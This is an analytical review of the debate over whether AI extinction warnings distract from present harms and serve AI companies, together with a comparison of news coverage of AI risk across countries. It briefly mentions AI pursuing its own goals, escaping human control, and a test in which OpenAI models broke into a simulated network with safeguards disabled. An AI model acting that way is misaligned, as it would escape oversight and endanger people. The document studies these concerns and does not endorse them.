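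## The dispute over whether extinction warnings distract the public and serve AI companies

Sanders and the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement all said or implied that their warnings were meant to benefit humanity. Critics doubt that humanity benefits from such warnings. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms and helps the companies building the technology. This argument became prominent with the open letters of 2023, and critics revived it in the autumn of 2026.

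The dispute conflates three questions: whether the warnings change what audiences worry about, whether they change what legislators do, and why people issue them. The answers can differ, since a frightened scientist could unintentionally help a company win lenient rules, while an executive's cynical attempt to distract the public could fail.

### The critics' case

The argument that extinction warnings distract the public rests on the limits of attention. The more committee sittings and newspaper pages go to machines that do not yet exist, the fewer are left for software that wrongly refuses someone a loan. For this reason, the editors of *Nature* urged people in June 2023 to stop talking about a future doomsday. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes their comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

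The people harmed when extinction warnings distract the public often have little voice in public debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this criticism to poorer countries. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots, and asks whose livelihood is at stake in fears of extinction. It also cites a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

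Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) aim to reconcile the two camps in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, but they also give the fullest list of what companies gain from extinction warnings. The warnings make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. They also let executives present themselves as the only people able to control the danger. Any burdensome rules that follow may shut out smaller rivals, and the focus on future systems spares companies questions about copyright and surveillance. Media companies gain too, because predictions of doom are dramatic. Bristow and colleagues add that academics and campaigners may promote corporate interests unintentionally, so this part of the case does not depend on bad faith.

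Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology able to destroy everyone also looks worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise treats the warnings as advertisements for the technology's power.

The critics also draw on history by comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953, American cigarette executives met to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives do something new by shifting attention from present harms to potential ones. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down catastrophe.

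The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Companies have usually called their products safe, because frightened people demand regulation. An industry that says its product might kill everyone may have found a cleverer strategy, or some of its leaders may believe the warning.

### Whether a useful warning can be true

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers the *Nature* editors with a rule from risk management. The worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail, and seven people died. Price suggests that no one can safely ignore a danger to the whole species unless it is at most as likely as a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million. Anyone who wants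 to set extinction aside would therefore have to be extremely sure that it won't happen.

Price also objects to attacks on the motives of those who warn. People often question the character of whoever gives a warning that threatens their plans, and good institutions filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Anyone can assess an argument without knowing who made it. But if the main evidence is that a company insider is frightened, the exception applies, because listeners are relying on the insider's word and a financial interest is a fair reason to trust it less. They can check whether people without that interest give the same warning. Price's example of a leading voice is Stuart Russell, a university professor.

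The rule establishes that extinction deserves some attention, but a committee can't use it to decide how many sittings to spend on the subject. Price would rather people work on both kinds of risk together, partly because decisions about today's systems limit later choices.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the critics' case into steps. On their reconstruction, extinction talk has four effects:

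- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame the public discussion around future risks.
- It turns legislators towards AI systems that do not exist yet.

Proponents of the argument conclude that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

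Swoboda and colleagues have good reason to say that investment and warnings may share a cause. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the increase and the warnings. Still, a lack of evidence that warnings raised investment does not show that they had no effect. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside executives. The Spanish and German press counts partly support them, since business was prominent there but far from dominant.

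They also reject the assumption, which researchers can test, that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the same point in its title.

### Effects on audiences

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether extinction warnings distract the public. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. All the groups then rated what AI might do.

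The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and a small value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
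| 2, May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, May | Same | Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, June | Same | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3, June | Same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3, June | Same | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which just missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A calculation from that experiment's coefficients and unadjusted p-values suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. Participants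 had evidently taken in the headlines, because their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale.

The impact ratings are the hardest to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of benefits and immediate harms. That is odd if they had human extinction in mind, and it suggests that the question did not measure severity very well.

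The experiments also do not fully test the critics' fear. The questionnaire asked everyone about immediate harms just after they had read about extinction, which gave them a reminder that newspaper readers don't get. A single set of headlines is a poor substitute for months of coverage. Emma Hoes describes the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

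Observational evidence is weaker but broadly consistent with the experiments. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis of Google searches, social media followers and grants. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the camp that worries about extinction. The analysis estimated how searches for 14 harms, critics and organisations changed with interest in existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the margin of error included zero. Of the other four, searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, both critics of present-day AI, rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell.

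This may mean that the warnings led people to search for the critics who responded to them more than for the harms those critics described. But I would not put much weight on four results out of 14, especially since the model depends on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search.

The grants show no sudden loss of funding either. In August 2023, after that spring's open letters, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take months to decide on grants, so these awards may partly reflect priorities set before the letters.

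### Jobs, children and extinction

Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to engage the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

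Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. The summary says that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician afterwards. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme may mobilise people less than its score suggests.

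If the ranking is right, extinction attracts relatively little public attention. That should reassure critics who worry that the warnings distract voters, but it is less reassuring for those who worry about ministers and their advisers, who may respond to different arguments.

Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who want to prevent catastrophes, recommend doing so by appealing to more familiar worries. People angry about a chatbot's role in a suicide might demand safety testing, audits and legal liability, and the same rules could later guard against larger dangers. The campaigners admit that this approach could instead produce little more than age limits on chatbots.

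Their advice would create a problem for anyone coding beneficiaries. A campaigner who followed it would speak publicly for workers or children while worrying mainly about humanity as a whole. Coders would correctly enter "workers" or "children", but their data would not record the strategy behind the claim.

### Effects on legislation

Experiments on readers cannot show whether extinction warnings changed laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that the warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

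As evidence about institutions, Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In her September 2023 speech, von der Leyen cited the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

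This sequence fits the critics' account, but it fits other explanations too. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after the speech, so the warning did not stop a law aimed largely at present uses of AI. Companies also had more ordinary arguments for weakening it, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

Swoboda and colleagues give examples that count against the claim of distraction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The American state committees' reports, which emphasize discrimination, also support their argument. The best counterexample to it is the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda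 and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally choose global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others.

These cases show that legislators kept addressing present harms, but nobody appears to have measured what they would have done without the extinction warnings. Researchers could, for example, track committee agendas before and after a prominent warning and compare them with agendas in places where it got little coverage.

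Two other facts count against the claim that companies want burdensome rules to shut out rivals. The bill that Newsom vetoed covered the largest models, so its costs would have fallen mainly on the companies that supposedly benefit from such rules. Altman also later turned against government approval of new models. Critics can answer that companies like the idea of regulating future systems, which places no burden on them, but resist actual bills. This is more plausible, but it is no longer the claim that incumbents want burdensome rules.

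### Motives

Kayser-Bril considers it duplicitous that executives signed the pause letter in 2023 and then did not pause. But few people from the leading laboratories signed it, and the only executive Kayser-Bril names is Musk. Kayser-Bril also says that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for a high-speed railway in California. Even if that is true, it is evidence only about Musk. Kayser-Bril does not insist on a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the warnings and used them.

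Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this to suggest that the company wanted less talk of danger of any kind. I don't think this follows, because a company could welcome its chief executive's general remarks about humanity's future and still fear an employee's specific complaint about a product.

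Another reply is that the warnings are bad for AI companies' business. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that they invite pauses on data centres and could hurt the companies' plans to sell shares, so they would be a "massive failure" as marketing. It adds that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs. Bristow and colleagues say that media companies profit too. If gaining from a warning proved insincerity, almost everyone who discusses the subject would count as insincere.

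*Talking existential risk into being* judges the extinction argument by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standards of truth, truthfulness and rightness, and finds problems on all three. Its finding on truthfulness is doubtful, because public statements are poor evidence of whether speakers mean what they say.

Some critics distinguish the effects of extinction warnings from the motives of the people who give them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real problems worse. He also rejects attacks on the character of a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had given such a warning. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks the insiders' probability estimates but argues that dismissing everything they say as industry talk is too easy.

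Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes the industry's influence to whom journalists treat as experts. According to the article, journalists are credulous towards anyone from the industry, optimist or pessimist, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box". Barakat noticed much the same habit in the *New York Times*. The criticism applies even if every insider is sincere. Coders can check it by recording how reporters describe each speaker.

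### Disagreement over forecasts

Anyone who calls a warning a distraction assumes that it gets more attention than it deserves. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how likely extinction is, and there is some evidence about where people disagree on that.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme, between 2018 and March 2026. They extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each one. Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, with 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

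In the debate about existential risk, an average of 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11 per cent about values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts.

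The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions, and speakers left values unstated especially often. Two people checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, which supports the extraction more than the comparisons built on it. The guests are also an unusual group, and Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, not people who warn of extinction with people who call such warnings a distraction. They make no claim about anyone's motives. Still, their result suggests that better evidence about how AI systems behave could narrow the dispute, at least for listeners who have not yet taken a side.

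### Who is threatened and who should decide

People who agreed on the forecasts could still disagree about who should have the final say. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts on this point. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments intervene. The others are a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy.

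| | MIRI, 2025 | Andreessen, 2023 | DAIR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that pursues its own goals | Stagnation and regulation | Technology that entrenches inequality |
| Who is threatened | All of humanity | Everyone who would gain from growth, by implication | Marginalised communities |
| Who gains from AI | Those who control it, briefly, and then AI itself | "Builders", and through markets everyone | Existing elites, unless others resist |
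| Who should decide | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities affected |
| What should happen | An international "off switch" | Faster development | Technology that communities need, and a right to refuse the rest |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. This describes MIRI's text better than DAIR's, which presents technology as something people can reshape or reject. They also write that DAIR criticises both MIRI's "existential panic" and Andreessen's enthusiasm, although the DAIR text is older than the other two. Because the comparison uses only one text for each camp, it can illustrate the three positions but cannot show how common they are.

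The positions of Andreessen and MIRI complicate the claim that extinction warnings serve the industry. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, treats such warnings as an enemy of progress, while MIRI accuses the laboratories of failing to take the problem seriously. MIRI and DAIR both want someone outside the companies to be able to stop a technology, but MIRI would give that power to governments acting together, and DAIR to the people the technology affects.

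## News coverage of AI risk compared across countries, 2020 to 2026

Newspapers in different countries may differ in how much they cover extinction, lost jobs or faked images. Most of the press counts so far covered one country at a time, and Zai and colleagues pooled the four countries they studied. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 applied the same coding to the press of several countries. They used language models to analyze thousands of articles, all in English and nearly all from 2022 to 2024. They did not code who issued each warning or who was urged to act, so their results concern only what newspapers present as dangerous.

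### Six kinds of risk in 27 countries

The widest comparison comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched for online news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 AI-related terms, which returned 1.2 million links. After they removed company blogs, outlets without a usable rating of political leaning, and pages that were paywalled or no longer available, 42,853 articles remained.

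GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect of AI that an article reported. It found 47,731 such effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by type of risk, with almost perfect agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97), and the model sorted the rest. The researchers took the types from a list that others had compiled from government and company policies, and added existential risk and environmental harm.

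The table gives the percentage of the 16,312 articles that mention each kind of risk. Dashes mark values that the researchers show only in a chart.

| Risk | All | Africa | Asia | Europe | Middle East | North America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6 | 55.6 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 43.0 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 34.3 | – | 32.9 | 38.3 |
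| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2 | 15.1 | – | 16.0 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Content safety (abuse images, hate speech) | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 7.6 | – |
| Existential | 7.2 | Lowest | – | 9.0 | About 9 | 6.7 | – |
| Environmental | 1.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Existential risk appears in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.2 per cent of the articles that report any harm but under 3 per cent of all the AI articles the researchers read.

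Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but that depends on which categories the researchers kept. The model sorted the summaries into 12 categories, and the researchers reported only the six in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had marked. Existential risk comes ninth, with 1,647 summaries, when all 12 are ranked by number of summaries. The categories ahead of it include technical and operational failures (6,766), governance problems, false information and poor usability. The model was bad at recognising several of the 12 categories, so ninth place is approximate.

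The model was better at recognising existential risk. It found 95 per cent of the cases that people had marked, and three-quarters of its flags were correct. At those rates it would flag about 48 summaries for every 38 real cases, so the true share of articles may be nearer 6 per cent than 7. The published instructions for the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because text was copied by mistake from the entry on ethics. Either the error is only in the published version, or the model classified summaries by the label rather than the definition.

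Allaham and colleagues write that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe and fifth elsewhere, but in their figures it ranked fifth in Europe too, behind content safety.

The samples cover their regions unevenly. Britain and Ireland supply 87 per cent of the European articles, the United States 91 per cent of the North American ones, and India nearly half of the Asian ones. The Middle Eastern articles come only from Israel (92 per cent) and Turkey. There are no articles from Latin America. Germany and France together contribute 470 articles, presumably from outlets that write in English for foreign readers.

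The researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent) and environmental harm less often (0.7 against 2.4 per cent). Outlets that the website calls "least biased" reported nearly every risk less often than those on either side.

Some of the regional results by political leaning rest on very few articles. In Oceania, 23.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, the highest figure for any group of outlets in any region, and 61.5 per cent mentioned societal risks. These percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13. The sample could be a multiple of 13, but the researchers say that such outlets were only marginally present, so the highest figure may rest on three articles. In Asia, right-leaning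 outlets led on existential risk with a total of 25 articles on all risks.

### Jobs and misuse in six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a narrower comparison by the same researchers. It covers the same months as their 27-country study and uses much the same method, but sorts the harms by the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue that Migineishvili and colleagues compared with American state reports. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.90 on a test set of 300 summaries, compared with 0.60 for the longer list of categories in the 27-country study.

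| Percentage of articles mentioning | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
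| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| *Number of articles* | *7,983* | *2,114* | *1,255* | *561* | *266* | *206* |

For each row, Allaham and colleagues ran a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles in each country with the number expected if every country had the same rate. Across all six countries, 36.1 per cent of articles mention socioeconomic or environmental harm. At that rate India would have 454 such articles, but it has 363. The test squares each such gap, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. The total for this row is 54.8. If all six countries had the same rate, a total above 11.1 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

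By this standard, countries differ on every risk except privacy and security. But running seven tests carries a fair chance of at least one false positive. A common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. The p-values in the first four rows of the table are well below the corrected threshold, while those for misinformation (p = 0.026) and human-computer interaction (p = 0.04) are above it.

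The test also assumes that the articles are independent, which is hard to accept for the two smallest samples. The *Jerusalem Post* published 71 per cent of the Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 72 per cent of the South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why these two countries lead on discrimination and toxic content, though they say they lack the local expertise to interpret such results. The interests of the two newsrooms could explain this pattern just as well.

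India's figures may be low simply because its articles mention fewer separate harms, an average of 2.6 compared with 3.0 in the United States and 3.1 in Britain. Articles that mention fewer harms will miss more categories, and the Indian articles may mention fewer only because they are shorter.

Comparing the rows within each country avoids this problem. American and South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic harm, which includes job losses, more often than misuse. Indian, Australian and Israeli outlets mentioned misuse more often, and British outlets mentioned the two almost equally often.

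No row covers extinction risk alone. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, as well as software that makes mistakes or whose decisions cannot be explained. A high figure in that row could therefore reflect many warnings about superintelligence or many complaints about chatbots.

### Left and right in the United States

Left- and right-leaning American outlets raised very different concerns within the same categories. In articles about discrimination, right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than insults to men. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman after a false match by facial recognition. Counting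 articles about "discrimination" combines these complaints, although people who want the problems raised by right-leaning outlets fixed might well oppose remedies for those reported by left-leaning outlets.

Coverage of safety split in a similar way. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humankind or escaping human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak safeguards. The 27-country study also found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often, but the two studies draw on overlapping collections of articles, so neither does much to confirm the other.

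Some of the politicised wording that Allaham and colleagues quote may come from GPT-4o rather than the newspapers, because the model summarised each harm instead of copying out the sentence.

The right-leaning group is also an odd sample of the American right. Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post published 430 of its roughly 463 articles. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, so it would be expected to find such bias in chatbots. Over a third of the left-leaning articles came from Mashable, which mostly covers technology and entertainment. The outlets counted as American and "least biased" include *The Economist*, which is British, and Channel NewsAsia, which is based in Singapore.

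The way studies divide risks into categories can reverse a result. In the 27-country study, right-leaning North American outlets reported societal risks more than any other group, in 58.8 per cent of their articles. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental risks least, in 25.7 per cent, compared with 35 to 40 per cent for the other groups. This is probably because the 27-country study puts political manipulation in the same category as job losses, while the six-country study puts it under misuse, which right-leaning outlets reported more than the other groups did, at 43.1 per cent.

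### The moral of the story in four regions

Piper and Pearman asked more broadly what lesson each article seemed to teach. Their data consist of 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 are about AI. The other 4,000, which serve as a comparison, mention AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, as stories about Air India did.

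Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each summarize the moral of every article in one sentence and then reduce it to at most three keywords. For example, the moral of a report on the Norvane march might be that companies should not put savings before people, and its keywords "responsibility" and "fairness". They counted an article as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13, which includes "risk", "safety" and "privacy". They used a second list, with words such as "progress", "growth" and "efficiency", to identify stories about innovation.

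North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other three regions. Their distinctive keywords included "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed". "Prosperity", "competitiveness" and "cooperation" were more typical of the other regions.

The "cautionary" category is broad because its word list also includes "trust", "transparency" and "responsibility". An admiring profile of a company that promises trustworthy AI could therefore get the same code as an article warning of extinction.

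Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American newspapers are negative about AI in particular or about the news in general. The models labelled each article positive, neutral or negative, and a statistical model produced the following estimates.

| Share of articles labelled negative | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8 to 14.7% |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9 to 24.5% |

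North American newspapers were more negative about both AI and other subjects, though they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same label, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that most of the caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting.

That conclusion is plausible, but their adjustment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The models were instructed to judge how each article portrayed *AI*, not the article's tone. An article that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so holding the portrayal constant removes much of what the researchers wanted to explain, whether it comes from general gloom or from real concern about AI. The comparison articles would be better evidence, but if the models answered the same question about those, they were judging the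 portrayal of AI in articles that hardly mention it.

The remaining 5 points are also an average across regions that differ from one another. After the adjustment, North America and the Middle East did not detectably differ (p = 0.77), but the odds of a cautionary moral were still about 35 per cent lower in the Chinese newspapers and 21 per cent lower in the Indian ones.

Two human readers judged 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. This was an easier test than coding the articles independently, because the readers only had to accept or reject words a model had already chosen. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only slightly to moderately. But the North American gap appeared with each model separately, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn.

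North American coverage of AI was most negative in stories about politics, followed by law, the media and entertainment, and more positive in stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance. Stories about AI in the media may be negative because journalists worry more about AI in their own industry, or because they hear more about the harm it does there.

### Chinese newspapers in English

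The Chinese articles in Piper and Pearman come from two newspapers with different owners and readers. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published 986 of them, and *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper that presents China to foreigners, published 700. Piper and Pearman's published figures combine the two, so they cannot show whether state media were more favourable to AI than the Hong Kong paper. North America remained distinctive when *China Daily* was left out, but that is a weaker finding because the comparison still included India and the Middle East.

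An earlier study by Nguyen and Hekman also used the *South China Morning Post*, comparing it with the *Washington Post*. The 27-country study includes 549 articles from China but combines them with nearly 5,000 from India and other Asian coverage.

These samples show how some outlets in China describe AI to people who read English. Readers of the *People's Daily* may get a different picture, and officials may speak differently at a party meeting than at a conference abroad. A study of official claims would need Chinese texts and coders who can read them, with separate codes for state media, commercial media and officials.

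### Counts of incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses news reports to track harm from AI in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or neither.

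The totals have grown quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026, the monitor's front page listed about 19,533. Monthly incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index. The separate AI Incident Database, built largely from news articles that people submit, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

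The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so these figures do not show that coverage of AI became more alarming.

Comparisons over several years are also difficult because the OECD replaced its older software with language models in November 2024. Part of any change across that date may come from the new method, which the OECD has also been using to reclassify earlier events.

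Hazards are difficult to use in a study of claims because the monitor can list a warning as a hazard. On 1 December 2026 it listed a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets. It also listed the Danish central bank's concern about cyberattacks and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. If more people issue warnings and newspapers report them, the number of hazards will rise even if no AI system has become more dangerous. The line between hazard and incident is also unclear. One "incident" included a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network with its safeguards switched off.

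The monitor records who is affected, such as children or workers, which is close to the object of a claim, but it doesn't record who makes the claim or whom they address. Its country label shows where an event happened, not where the newspaper was published, so an American incident reported in a British newspaper is labelled as American. The monitor therefore can't show which country's press worries most about AI.

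The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty with totals by using shares. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares grow, some shrink, and others rise and fall. A theme can lose share even if its number of reports grows, as could happen with scientists in coverage of climate change.

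### National differences that hold up

The multi-country studies often use the same place name for different sets of countries or news outlets. "Middle East" means Israel and Turkey in the 27-country study, but newspapers in the United Arab Emirates plus Qatar's Al Jazeera English in Piper and Pearman. Piper and Pearman's largest North American source is the *Wall Street Journal*, while *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supply the most American articles in the six-country study. The six-country study could use only 17.5 per cent of the articles it had identified, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer available.

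The search terms for the six countries also came mainly from the *New York Times*, and a few came from reports in the AI Incident Database. They include "predictive policing" and "self-driving car". An Indian or South African reporter's article about a local welfare system would not appear in the data if it used none of these terms.

The best-supported difference is that large North American newspapers portray AI more negatively than the English-language press of India, China and the Gulf. The gap is large and does not depend on any single newspaper or language model. Piper and Pearman also cite a 12-country study by Muhammad Ittefaq and co-authors that found more negative coverage in North America. It is uncertain how much of this negativity reflects concern about AI and how much reflects the usual tone of American news.

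The contrast between American attention to jobs and Indian attention to misuse is less secure. At least 39 per cent of the American articles came from seven business outlets, including *Forbes* and CNBC, which would cover jobs and markets in any country. Three-quarters of the Indian articles came from the *Times of India* and the broadcaster NDTV, which cover general news and have more reason to report misuse such as a faked video of a film star. Comparing only the two countries' business newspapers might show no difference.

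North American outlets mentioned existential risk in 6.7 per cent of their articles about AI harms, slightly below the average for all regions, while European outlets, most of them British or Irish, did so in 9.0 per cent. A larger share of right-leaning outlets cannot account for the European figure, because such outlets averaged only 9.1 per cent worldwide and made up just 12 per cent of the European sample. Popular newspapers may account for it, if they print more stories about killer robots than the American business press does. The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 may also account for it, because it gave British reporters a domestic reason to write about the subject.

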